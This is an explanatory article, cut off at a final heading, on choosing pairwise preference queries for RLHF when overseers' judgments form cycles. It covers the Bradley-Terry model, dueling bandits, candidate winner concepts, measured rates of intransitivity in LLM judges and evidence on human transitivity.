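# What preference queries should aim for when judgments are intransitive

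## What is a preference query, and why do cycles make its goal unclear?

A preference query is a request for an overseer to say which of two responses to the same prompt is better. The overseer may be one person, a group of people, or a large language model (LLM). Developers use the answers in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods for training a language model to produce responses that overseers prefer. The model being trained is called the policy, and developers can sample any number of different responses from it for a given prompt.

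Judgments take more effort to collect than responses. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) gives the example of medical assistance, where each label may require an expert's knowledge and careful thought. The number of possible queries also grows quickly, since n responses make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collects one response per prompt from each of 30 open-weight models and asks its judge about one of the 435 possible pairs for each prompt.

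A query rule picks the pair of responses to compare. In the pipeline that Melikidze and colleagues built, a reward model (a network that predicts a quality score for each response) estimates each candidate's quality and how uncertain that estimate is. The query rule uses these estimates to choose two candidates, an LLM judge compares them, and the verdict joins the data used to retrain the reward model before the next batch of prompts. The choice of pairs matters a good deal here because, using as little as a sixth of the labels, their best rules gave results comparable to or better than those of fixed selection schemes.

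Zhao and Jun would spend the labeling budget on near-ties, because a learner is most likely to get the direction of those wrong. Melikidze and colleagues would spend it on pairs with a large predicted gap in quality. Their advice conflicts because their goals differ. Zhao and Jun want a model that predicts the preferred response correctly for every pair, while Melikidze and colleagues want pairs that make good training examples. Both papers also assume that the judgments reflect one score per response, which is why cycles cause trouble.

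### The preference matrix and the margin

Let p(a,b) be the probability that the overseer prefers response a to response b. The preference matrix is the table of these probabilities, with one row and one column per response. For any overseer, p(a,b) + p(b,a) = 1, so p(a,a) = 1/2.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) defines a group's matrix entry as the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers a to b. For one person, the entry is the share of occasions on which that person would pick a. A group entry of 2/3 can therefore mean that everyone wavers, or that two thirds of the group firmly prefer a and one third firmly prefer b, and the matrix doesn't show which.

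The margin, 2p(a,b) − 1, is often easier to work with than the probability. It runs from −1 (a always loses) through 0 (an even split) to +1 (a always wins), so a probability of 0.75 is a margin of 0.5. Readers may need to check which of the two a paper uses. For example, *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) calls the table of margins a "preference matrix".

The learner can't observe the matrix directly. Each query returns one outcome, like a toss of a coin with bias p(a,b), and the learner estimates that bias from the share of wins so far. Smaller margins require more queries. By the usual normal approximation, a 95% confidence interval excludes an even split after roughly 100 queries for a 60–40 preference and roughly 10,000 for a 51–49 preference.

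### One score per response: the Bradley-Terry model

Estimating 435 probabilities separately is beyond most budgets. The standard shortcut is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which gives each response a score r and sets

p(a,b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

The formula depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 1/2, and each extra point of difference multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula by modeling a noisy judge, who perceives each response's true score plus a random error and picks the response with the larger total. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the judge's choice probabilities match the formula exactly.

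Take three responses with scores 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The model then fixes the whole preference matrix:

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

The model is attractive because, if it is right, judgments on A–B and B–C settle A–C, so nobody has to ask about that pair. Odds multiply along a chain, so odds of 2.72 to 1 for both A over B and B over C imply odds of 7.39 to 1 for A over C, which is the 0.88 in the corner. Describing preferences among thirty responses takes only 29 score differences.

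In standard RLHF, developers fit the scores to the recorded judgments by maximum likelihood, then train the policy to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Within this framework, choosing queries is a problem of experimental design. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats it as picking each comparison to improve the estimate of the reward model under a limited annotation budget, and extends the choice to which annotator should answer. All of this assumes that the judgments reflect one common truth. Halpern and colleagues point out that when two annotators give opposite answers, the standard approach treats both as noisy observations of that truth.

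### Dueling bandits and two ways of keeping score

An older formulation, the dueling bandit problem, needs no scores. Yue, Broder and colleagues introduced it in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (2009). In the ordinary bandit problem, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", a gambler pulls one lever and sees a payout. In the dueling version, a learner repeatedly picks two options and sees only which one won. A preference query that compares two responses is a duel of this kind.

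One of the two ways researchers judge a learner in this setting is by its regret, the total loss from showing inferior options while learning. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) gives the common definition, which averages the best option's probabilities of beating each of the two options in the duel, then subtracts one half. With the scores above, a query on B and C has a regret of 0.31, a query on A and B has a regret of 0.12, and a query that pits A against itself has none. The learner can reach zero regret only by giving up new information. A milder version, weak regret, is zero whenever at least one of the two options is the best one.

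The other measure is identification. The learner queries until it is confident enough to name a winner, and it is judged by how many queries it needs to keep its chance of error below some limit, say 5%. Every query counts the same, however poor the two responses are. Wang and Ding (2026) prove in *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* that the expected number of queries need only grow in proportion to the number of options, provided the closest pair stays a fixed distance from an even split.

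Regret makes sense for a chat service that shows live users two answers side by side, because those users have to read the bad answers. When paid annotators are building a dataset, identification is closer to measuring the real cost.

Both measures share a weakness, because they depend on there being a best option. Regret is the distance from that option, and identification ends when the learner names it. Busa-Fekete and colleagues assume that a best option exists while they set up their definitions. Wang and Ding assume a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other with probability above one half.

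### Three consistent overseers, one inconsistent group

That assumption can fail with three perfectly sensible people. Suppose the first ranks the responses A-B-C, from best to worst, the second B-C-A and the third C-A-B. Their answers to the three possible queries are these:

| Query | Ranking A-B-C | Ranking B-C-A | Ranking C-A-B | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B? | A | B | A | A, by 2/3 |
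| B or C? | B | B | C | B, by 2/3 |
| C or A? | A | C | C | C, by 2/3 |

This is the Condorcet paradox, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician. The group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by a margin of 1/3, even though nobody made a mistake and all three would give the same answers tomorrow. Such a loop is called a cycle, and preferences that contain one are intransitive.

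No set of scores reproduces these numbers. If A scores above B and B scores above C, then A scores above C, but the majority prefers C to A. In the Bradley-Terry model, odds of 2 to 1 for A over B and for B over C multiply to 4 to 1 for A over C, so the model predicts that A beats C with probability 0.8, while the actual figure is 0.33.

Changing the formula would not let scores represent a cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, require only that the majority's choice in each pair get the higher score, whatever the exact probabilities. They prove that, when no pair is exactly tied, such scores exist if and only if the preferences contain no cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) observes that even systems with several reward dimensions usually combine them into one number before deciding, so they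 cannot express a cycle either.

If a developer fits Bradley-Terry scores anyway, with equally many queries on all three pairs, the best fit gives A, B and C the same score. This describes the group as indifferent, even though every pair had a two-to-one majority. With one pair missing, the fit does produce a winner. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) uses this example to show that the result depends on which comparisons the data contain. With the same overseers and the same opinions, leaving out A–C puts A on top, leaving out A–B puts B on top, and leaving out B–C puts C on top.

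Disagreement in a group is only one way to get a cycle. There are three sources, and they call for different treatment:

- Random error: an overseer who answers with some randomness can produce a cycle by accident, especially where margins are small and each pair has had only a few queries.
- Several criteria in one head: an overseer who compares responses on accuracy, brevity and tone, and picks whichever wins on two of the three, can go round in a circle with no randomness at all, and May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued long ago that individual preferences are often too intransitive for any utility scale to fit them.
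- Disagreement between overseers: a population can have cyclic preferences, as Dudík and colleagues note, even when every member's own preferences are transitive.

Repeating the queries averages out random error but does not reduce the other two. Pásztor and colleagues cite earlier reports of cycles in both human feedback and LLM judgments.

### Choosing what to look for

A best response can exist even when other responses form a cycle. Liu and colleagues give a matrix of four responses in which three form a cycle and the fourth beats each of them, with probabilities of 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51. No scores fit this matrix, but the fourth response is a Condorcet winner, and a learner can find it with enough queries. Wang and Ding's guarantee covers such cases because it allows cycles among the other responses.

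The difficulty arises when every response loses to some other response. If there are no ties, this always involves a cycle. Suppose we start from any response and repeatedly move to one that beats it. Because there are finitely many responses, we must eventually return to one we have already visited.

More queries don't help in that case. In the three-overseer example, a thousand further judgments on each pair would bring the three estimates closer to 2/3 each, and those majorities are the reason the group has no best response. A knockout tournament would still produce a winner, but even with perfect knowledge of every majority, the winner would depend on the order of the matches. If A faces B first and the winner faces C, C wins. If B faces C first, A wins the tournament, and if C faces A first, B wins.

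So the developer has to choose a substitute for "best" before choosing a query rule. Busa-Fekete and colleagues make this a condition on stating the problem at all. Once the pairwise probabilities need not be coherent, the procedure that turns them into a ranking has to be part of the specification, because the data do not supply one. Which substitute should preference queries aim for, when the purpose is to train a policy on overseers who are inconsistent, singly or together? There are four main candidates:

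- the Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other response with probability above one half, if there is one;
- the Copeland winner, a response that beats the largest number of other responses, whatever the margins;
- the Borda winner, the response with the highest average probability of beating a randomly drawn opponent;
- the von Neumann winner, a probability distribution over responses that beats or ties every single response on average.

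## How often do preferences over responses form cycles?

The choice between these four targets matters more when cycles are common. Published rates of intransitivity for LLM judges range from about 2% to 68%, mostly because researchers counted different things.

### Four measures of intransitivity

The simplest measure is the share of triples that are cyclic. A judge compares three responses to one prompt, two at a time, and the researcher checks whether the three preferences form a cycle. The three comparisons have eight possible patterns of results, and two of these are cycles, one in each direction, so a judge who tossed a fair coin for every pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time. A judge with a cycle rate of 20% is therefore only slightly better than guessing.

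Some researchers report the same information as a coefficient of consistency, which Kendall and Smith introduced in 1940. It equals 1 if no triples are cyclic and 0 if as many are cyclic as possible. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this maximum falls toward 25% of triples as the number of items grows. For large sets, the share of cyclic triples is therefore about (1 − coefficient) / 4, so a coefficient of 0.9 means that about 2.5% of triples are cyclic.

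Other researchers report the share of larger sets of responses that contain at least one cycle. This share rises with the size of the set even if the judge is equally consistent throughout, because a set of four responses contains four triples, a set of five contains ten and a set of seven contains 35. The coin-tossing judge would produce at least one cycle in 62.5% of sets of four, 88% of sets of five and 99.8% of sets of seven.

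Another measure is the share of responses that belong to a cyclic component, which counts responses instead of triples or sets. A cyclic component is a group of responses in which a chain of preferences leads from every member to every other. A single preference judgment can move the share from 0 to 100%. Suppose a judge ranks fourteen responses consistently, except that it prefers the worst to the best. Every response in between is then on a loop, because the best beats it, it beats the worst, and the worst beats the best. All fourteen responses belong to one component, although only 12 of the 364 triples (3.3%) are cyclic.

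The last measure, cyclic energy, uses the strength of each preference as well as its direction. The researcher converts each probability to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which in the Bradley-Terry model equals the difference between two scores. The next step is to find the scores whose differences come closest to the log-odds, by least squares, with more weight on pairs that have more votes. Cyclic energy is the part of the weighted sum of squares that the scores leave unexplained, as a share of the total. For three responses with equal weights it comes to

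(x + y + z)² / (3(x² + y² + z²)),

where x, y and z are the log-odds of A over B, B over C, and C over A. In the example with three overseers, all three log-odds are ln 2, so the share is 100% and scores explain nothing.

Preferences can have cyclic energy without forming a cycle, though, so cyclic energy is evidence against scores, which is a weaker finding than evidence of cycles. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives a case in which the log-odds of A over B and of A over C are small and equal, while those of B over C are five times as large. With probabilities of about 52.5%, 52.5% and 62%, the majorities consistently rank the responses A-B-C. But if A is better than B, A should beat C by more than B does, and here it beats C by less. By the formula above, 31% of the energy is cyclic. The best-fitting scores even put B above A, so a developer who relied on them would pick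 the wrong response even though every majority in the data was right.

### LLM judges, triple by triple

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested two judges on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions ranging from information searches to coding problems. They chose four triples of models, some with large gaps in quality and some with small ones, and had each judge compare the three models' responses to every instruction in pairs. LLM judges often favor a response because of its position in the prompt. To limit this bias, Xu and colleagues ran each comparison twice in each order and averaged the judge's probabilities.

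GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed cycles on 4.0% of instructions (32 of 805) when the three models being compared were far apart in quality, and on 8.5% (68 of 805) when all three were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences formed cycles on 21% to 23% of instructions regardless of the quality gaps, not far from the rate expected from coin tosses. Xu and colleagues suspect that the weaker judge could not distinguish the responses, so its biases determined its choices.

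Counting cyclic triples treats a near-tie and a flat contradiction alike. If the judge is certain that A beats B and that B beats C, the triple is cyclic whether the judge gives A a 49% chance against C or no chance at all. So Xu and colleagues also measured the size of the contradiction. They used the Bradley-Terry formula to predict each preference from the other two, then compared the prediction with the judge's actual probability. GPT-4-Turbo again did worst on the triple of similar models, and GPT-3.5-Turbo was roughly twice as inconsistent as GPT-4-Turbo.

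Three other groups have published rates per triple, or figures that convert to them, on different material:

- Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, used two Llama-3 judges on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses for preference training. They recorded a violation whenever the judge preferred A to B and B to C but did not prefer A to C. That rule may also catch cases where the judge called A and C a tie.
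- Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, studied answers to long-form questions, the kind that need several sentences of explanation. They asked each judge three times about every pair and took the majority verdict.
- Pokharel and colleagues had three small open models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters each, decide which of two households was more vulnerable to homelessness or which of two emergency patients a doctor should see first.

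| Judge | Source | Material | Cyclic triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | Xu and colleagues | AlpacaEval | 4.0% to 8.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Xu and colleagues | AlpacaEval | 20.9% to 22.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | Tripathi and colleagues | UltraFeedback | 7.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | Tripathi and colleagues | UltraFeedback | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | Jahan and colleagues | long-form answers | 4.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout | Jahan and colleagues | long-form answers | 12.2% |
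| Gemini-2.5-flash | Jahan and colleagues | long-form answers | 15.3% |
| three 7B to 8B models | Pokharel and colleagues | households and patients | about 2% to 5% |
| fair coin | (calculation) | any | 25% |

The rates that Jahan and colleagues report may be somewhat too high for this comparison. They set aside as untestable any triple in which response B beats both A and C, because such a triple is transitive whichever of A and C is preferred. B should come out on top in about a third of transitive triples, so if the reported rates leave these out of the denominator, Gemini-2.5-flash's 15.3% corresponds to about 11% of all triples. They don't say which denominator they used.

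The last judges in the table look surprisingly consistent for their size. Their coefficients of consistency were between 0.79 and 0.93, which convert to the 2% to 5% shown. Much of this is probably because the households ranged from low to high priority and the patients from life-threatening emergencies to minor complaints, so a random triple usually contained some easy comparisons. The candidates in a preference dataset are often much closer together, and for GPT-4-Turbo, at least, closeness doubled the rate of cycles.

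### Larger sets, and the figure of 68%

In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) looked at sets of four and five responses to questions from the MT-Bench and ArenaHard benchmarks. In their baseline procedure, the judge compares each pair in both orders, and differing verdicts are recorded as a tie. They count a set as intransitive if it contains a cycle or a contradiction involving ties, such as A tying with B and B with C while A beats C.

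By this measure, 11.7% of GPT-4o's sets of four and 24.3% of its sets of five were intransitive. The rates were lower for Llama-3.1-70B, at 7.2% and 15.2%, and much higher for the small Llama-3.2-3B, at 32% and 55%. These figures are compatible with the lower rates per triple, because a set of four counts as intransitive if just one of its four triples is. So 11.7% of sets could correspond to as few as 2.9% of triples.

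Wang and colleagues found that most of the violations came from ties. When they added up the judge's probabilities from the two response orders and took the most likely verdict instead of declaring a tie, GPT-4o's rates fell to 2.8% and 6.0%. With the same judge and responses, changing how order-dependent answers were recorded cut the rate by a factor of four.

Consistency also doesn't improve reliably with size or with training in reasoning. In the same experiments, the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 was more consistent than the 27-billion version. A reasoning model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama had violations in 45% of sets of four, compared with 20% for Llama-3.1-8B. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics damaged the reasoning model's ability to judge.

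The highest published figure comes from Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), who report in *ELSPR* that Qwen2.5-Max has a non-transitivity of 67.96% on AlpacaEval. This is the share of responses that belong to a cyclic component, not the share of judgments that contradict each other, and a single stray judgment can raise it to 100%. Yu and colleagues also compared many responses per question, from 21 models split into groups of 14 and 7, and larger sets allow more possible cycles.

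Yu and colleagues' treatment of ties raises the figure further. Like Wang and colleagues, they asked about every pair in both orders and recorded a tie when the verdicts differed. They then represented each tie as a link in both directions. Suppose a judge ranks fourteen responses perfectly, except that its verdict on any two neighbors in the ranking depends on which is shown first. The ties link each response to the one above it, so all fourteen fall into one component. Yu and colleagues exclude a component only if every pair in it is tied, so this one would count. The measure would be 100% for a judge that never preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

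Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the most recent judges in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, a study of moral choices. They used GPT-5.2, Llama 4 and versions of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Each model read short descriptions of seven kinds of wrongdoing, such as physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty, two at a time, and had to pick the worse one. Six levels of severity and two orders of presentation gave 12 sets per model and 60 in all. With reasoning switched off, Wasson and colleagues recorded the probabilities that the model gave to each possible first word, instead of sampling answers.

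In 36 of the 60 sets, one ranking of the seven items agreed with every majority preference. The other 24 sets (40%) contained at least one violation of transitivity. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, with a consistent ranking in 10 of its 12 sets, followed by DeepSeek with 9. All five models did far better than chance, since random choices would produce a consistent ranking of seven items in only about one of every 400 sets. Each set has 35 triples, so the 40% again implies only a low minimum rate of violations per triple, a little over 1%.

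Order effects were severe, however. Reversing the presentation order changed the ranking, or changed which triples violated transitivity, in 26 of 30 cases. Because each set used only one order, some of these violations probably reflect position more than any view about morality. It is also uncertain how well the results carry over to judging responses. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo are now mainly of historical interest, and newer models have also replaced GPT-5.2, so a developer would do better to measure their own judge than to rely on a rate from the table above. Pokharel and colleagues recommend running every comparison on a small sample (they used 30 items, or 435 pairs) and counting the cycles before choosing a judge.

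### What is known about people

The evidence about people is much thinner, partly because of how developers collect human preferences. To observe a cycle directly, a researcher needs judgments on all three pairs among three responses to the same prompt, preferably from the same person. A chat platform that shows a user two responses and records one vote collects only one of those judgments.

Large datasets don't necessarily help measure how often cycles occur. The collection that Jahan and colleagues assembled contains 1.3 million human preferences, but its largest source is a set of Reddit and Stack Exchange posts, where a comment counts as preferred to another if it appeared later and still ended up with a higher score. Preferences derived from numerical scores can't form a cycle, even if the voters' own preferences did. MT-Bench contains direct human judgments of six models' answers to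 each of 80 questions, but Tripathi and colleagues count only 1,689 judgments in its first-turn portion. Six answers make 15 pairs per question, or 1,200 pairs across all questions, which leaves about 1.4 judgments per pair. With so few, a cycle could easily be due to chance.

Xing's test pools votes to get around this. The data come from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Xing started with 57,477 votes on 64 models, dropped the ties (31% of the total), and kept pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. The largest connected group had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

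Random variation in votes produces some cyclic energy even if everyone's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. To find out how much, Xing fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the data and used them to simulate new votes on the same pairs 2,000 times. Cyclic energy averaged 2.5% across the simulations and stayed below 3.5% in 95% of them. The real votes had 4.2%, which would happen less than 1% of the time if the model were correct (p = 0.008), so no set of scores fully fits these votes.

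The excess is real but small. A vote between two options can carry at most one bit of information, and the best scores lose 0.0034 bits per vote, of which about 0.0013 remain after a rough correction for noise. The evidence weakened to p = 0.06 when Xing counted each tie as half a win for both sides, and it disappeared when the analysis also included pairs with few votes. No single loop of three models stood out from what chance would produce among so many loops. Cyclic energy can exist without a cycle, so the test does not establish that the voters' majority preferences form a cycle anywhere.

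The 74 pairs are only 15% of the 496 possible among 32 models, so the platform's choice of which models to match affected the result. A cycle among three models can show up only if the platform has collected enough votes on all three pairs.

Some later evidence goes against May's view that individuals' preferences are often intransitive. Wasson and colleagues cite several studies in which human choices, including moral ones, passed tests of transitivity once the tests allowed for random variation. For groups, Yu and colleagues quote a rate of only 65.7% for agreement between human annotators on AlpacaEval. That is enough disagreement for majority preferences to form cycles, though it doesn't show that they do.

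### Cycles on one prompt and cycles between models

Xing's test looked at cycles between models, with votes pooled over many prompts, while most of the figures for LLM judges are for cycles on a single prompt. Either kind of cycle can occur without the other.

Suppose a judge ranks answers from models A, B and C in the order A-B-C on one prompt, B-C-A on a second and C-A-B on a third. No prompt has a cycle, but the overall win rates do, for the same reason that three consistent overseers can form an inconsistent group. Conversely, a judge might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A on half the prompts, and the opposite on the other half. Every prompt would then have a cycle, but the overall win rates would not, because they would all be 50%.

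In practice, pooling preferences across instructions tends to hide cycles. Xu and colleagues computed GPT-4-Turbo's average preferences among 20 models and found no cycle in any of the 1,140 triples, although individual instructions regularly produced them. The cycles disappeared in the average because far more instructions gave consistent preferences. A few cycles between models appeared when they used a single call per comparison and a random order.

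Wasson and colleagues found a stronger version of the same effect. When they averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, four of the five models had a perfectly consistent ranking of the seven wrongs, and the four rankings were nearly identical. For at least three of these models, the pooled ranking did not match the ranking in any individual set. The exception was Llama 4, whose pooled choices still violated transitivity in 11 of the 35 triples, slightly more than random choices would on average.

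When training a policy, the cycles on a single prompt matter, because the policy has to answer that prompt however well it does on others on average. A leaderboard averages over prompts, so a lack of cycles there is poor evidence that the judge is consistent enough to supply training data. If the developer wants to satisfy a population, though, the query rule does have to handle cycles that arise from pooling people's preferences on one prompt.

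### Why more responses make a cycle almost certain

Even when only a small share of triples are cyclic, a prompt's responses can be almost certain to contain a cycle, because the number of triples grows with the cube of the number of responses. The pipeline of Melikidze and colleagues has 30 candidates per prompt, which make 4,060 triples. If 4% of them were cyclic, each prompt would have about 160 cyclic triples.

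Liu and colleagues prove that a group's majority preferences become very likely to contain a cycle as the number of responses grows. They assume at least three labelers, each with a strict ranking of all n responses drawn from what they call the Luce model. This model gives each response a positive weight and builds a ranking one response at a time, selecting each from those remaining with probability proportional to its weight. If all the weights are equal, every ranking is equally likely. Under these assumptions, the probability of at least one cycle is at least 1 − exp(−poly(n)), where poly(n) is a positive polynomial, so the chance of having no cycles shrinks at least exponentially as n grows.

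The case of equal weights and three labelers shows why. Three labelers can rank three responses in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, and 12 of these produce a cycle. Six of the 12 assign the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B to the three labelers in some order, and the other six do the same with the reversed rankings. So each triple has a 1 in 18 chance (5.6%) of being cyclic. This is within the range measured for LLM judges, although the cause is different. Ten responses form 120 triples, of which about 6.7 are cyclic on average. With 30 responses, the average is about 226.

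The theorem's assumptions limit what it can establish about real preferences. In rankings drawn as Liu and colleagues describe, the chance that response a comes before response b is w(a)/(w(a) + w(b)), where w is the weight. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with ln w as the score, so a very large population of such labelers would have no majority cycles. Cycles appear because only a few labelers decide each majority, and their rankings can form a cycle that the whole population's would not. This may well describe an annotation project with three or five people per prompt. But the theorem is not evidence that people in general have cyclic preferences, and it does not cover a single LLM judge that contradicts itself.

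Real labelers may also agree more than the model allows. If one response is correct and the others are plainly wrong, nearly everyone will put it first, and the rankings will be much more alike than independent draws from similar weights would be.

Measured rates at least move in the direction of the theorem. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the share of sets on which GPT-4o's judgments were intransitive doubled when the sets grew from four responses to five. Pokharel and colleagues ranked up to several hundred items at a time and found that the share of cyclic triples stayed roughly constant as they added more, which implies that the number of cyclic triples grew with the cube of the number of items. They take the constant rate as a sign that LLM judges do not behave like a Bradley-Terry model with evenly spaced scores, where the rate would fall toward zero. This inference seems too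 strong because their smaller sets were random samples from the larger ones. A random triple from a smaller set is therefore also a random triple from the larger set, so the rate would have stayed level under any model.

### A cycle somewhere and a cycle at the top

A Condorcet winner can exist even when weaker responses form cycles. The search for a winner therefore depends on how often cycles occur among the top responses, which is rarer than cycles occurring anywhere in the set.

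Liu and colleagues show that, for weights within a fixed range, the probability of a Condorcet winner also tends to zero as the number of responses, n, grows, but far more slowly than the probability of having no cycles. With three labelers it falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so going from 10 responses to 40 about halves it. With five labelers the rate is about n^(−2/3), and with any even number of labelers it is about 1/n. In this model, a cycle is practically certain over a wide range of set sizes where a Condorcet winner is still a realistic possibility.

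Most of the measures above don't show where in the ranking a cycle occurs. Suppose again that there are fourteen responses. If one beats all the others and the remaining thirteen form a single cyclic component, the share of responses in a cyclic component is 93%, yet there is a clear winner. If instead the top three form a cycle and the other eleven are in perfect order below them, the share is only 21%, but there is no winner.

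A cycle among exactly three responses always rules out a Condorcet winner, so the rate of cyclic triples is also the rate at which cycles leave sets of three without one. With three candidates per prompt, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences had no Condorcet winner on 4.0% to 8.5% of AlpacaEval instructions. Larger sets can contain a cycle and still have a winner, so the share with any transitivity violation gives only an upper limit. In the baseline results of Wang and colleagues, cycles in GPT-4o's preferences ruled out a winner in at most 11.7% of sets of four and 24.3% of sets of five. The true shares are probably much lower, because most of those violations involved ties and some of the rest must have occurred below the top-ranked response.

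It is less clear where in the quality range cycles tend to occur. Xu and colleagues cite Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), who found that intransitivity in games peaks among strategies of middling strength and fades toward the top. If responses behaved the same way, there would usually still be a Condorcet winner among the best ones. But a policy late in training produces candidates of similar quality, and GPT-4-Turbo's judgments formed cycles most often when the three models were hardest to tell apart. Comparing several good answers from one policy is more like comparing those three similar models than comparing strong models with weak ones.

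## Is an observed cycle an error or a stable preference?

GPT-4-Turbo's judgments formed cycles most often when the responses were close in quality, which is also when a judge is most likely to make mistakes. If a cycle is only a mistake, the developer should repeat the queries until the true ranking is clear. If the cycle is a stable preference of the overseer, repeating the queries wastes the budget, and the developer needs a target that doesn't depend on a ranking.

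### How often a consistent overseer seems to contradict itself

Suppose an overseer truly ranks three responses A-B-C, and each single judgment agrees with that ranking with probability q, independently of the others. Three judgments can then form a cycle in two ways. The overseer may get A–B and B–C right but A–C wrong, which has probability q²(1 − q), or get A–C right and the other two wrong, which has probability q(1 − q)². Together these come to

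q²(1 − q) + q(1 − q)² = q(1 − q).

An overseer who is right 90% of the time will therefore produce a cycle on 9% of triples. The rate rises to 16% at 80% accuracy and to 25% at 50% accuracy, which is the same as tossing a coin. Mistakes alone could produce any of the rates of cyclic triples measured for LLM judges, so a cycle rate by itself is weak evidence that a judge has stable cyclic preferences.

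Accuracy will usually differ between pairs, since A and C are further apart than A and B or B and C. If A, B and C have Bradley-Terry scores of 2, 1 and 0, the underlying probabilities contain no cycle, but judging each pair once still produces one 12.7% of the time.

Repeating the questions quickly removes this kind of cycle if the judgments are reasonably accurate. When q is 0.8, asking about each pair five times and taking the majority cuts the cycle rate from 16% to about 5.5%. When q is 0.55, five repeats only cut it from 24.8% to 24.1%, and reaching 5% would take about 260 judgments per pair.

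### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

Since overseers don't always give the same answer, researchers define transitivity in terms of probabilities. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that

if p(a,b) ≥ 1/2 and p(b,c) ≥ 1/2, then p(a,c) ≥ 1/2.

If no pair is exactly tied, this is equivalent to having no cycle in the majority preferences. Strong stochastic transitivity is stricter. Under the same two conditions, it requires p(a,c) to be at least as large as both p(a,b) and p(b,c), so the preference for a over c must be at least as clear as the preferences for a over b and for b over c.

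The Bradley-Terry model satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. Probabilities of 0.6 for A over B, 0.7 for B over C and 0.65 for A over C satisfy only the weak version, because 0.65 is less than 0.7. These preferences rank the responses A-B-C without a cycle, but no Bradley-Terry scores reproduce them. A study that rejects strong stochastic transitivity has found evidence against such scores, but it may not have found any cycles.

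### People whose rankings change

The best-known evidence for cycles in individuals comes from an experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky, published in 1969. He offered people pairs of gambles in which the larger prize came with a smaller chance of winning. Each person saw each pair 20 times, with other choices in between so they wouldn't remember their answers. Tversky counted someone as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it most of the time. By that definition, some of his participants had cyclic preferences.

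Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that a person can have a transitive ranking at every moment and still fail this test. They imagine a professor whose student repeatedly offers her a choice between two of three meeting places, A, B and C. She always picks the one nearer to where she has just taught, and she teaches in three different buildings over the week. As a result, she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Her three rankings, one for each building, combine into a cycle as the three overseers' rankings did earlier, but here they all belong to one person.

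This explanation has a limit that a developer can check. Any single ranking of A, B and C agrees with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". However a person's rankings vary, then,

p(A,B) + p(B,C) + p(C,A) ≤ 2.

The professor's choice probabilities add up to exactly 2, the maximum for any mixture of rankings. If an overseer chose A over B, B over C and C over A 80% of the time each, the total would be 2.4, so no mixture of rankings could produce those choices. The same limit applies to a group whose members each have a ranking. For up to five options, choices fit some mixture of rankings if and only if every triple stays within this limit in both directions around the cycle.

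Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data. Six of his eight participants had choice frequencies outside the limits, but only one by more than chance would readily explain. Tversky had selected those eight from 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to intransitivity. Regenwetter and colleagues then ran a similar experiment on 18 unselected students, using three sets of gambles. Of the 54 data sets, two violated the limits significantly, both from the same student. At the 5% level, we would expect two or three by chance alone.

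In their experiment, the number of cycles was also a poor guide to whether a data set fitted a mixture of rankings. The two data sets with significant violations contained 29 and 46 cyclic triples, out of a possible 100. Twelve of the other data sets had more than 29, and six of those fitted a mixture of rankings perfectly.

These results make it doubtful that individuals often have cyclic preferences at any given moment. But someone choosing queries can still face cycles, because a mixture of rankings can produce a majority cycle, like the professor's, that no amount of repetition removes. A 1985 reanalysis by Iverson and Falmagne, which Regenwetter and colleagues report, is more direct evidence of random error. It tested whether the majorities themselves formed cycles, and only one of Tversky's violations was statistically significant. All this evidence concerns choices between a few simple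 options, and people comparing long pieces of text may behave differently.

### Errors that repetition doesn't remove

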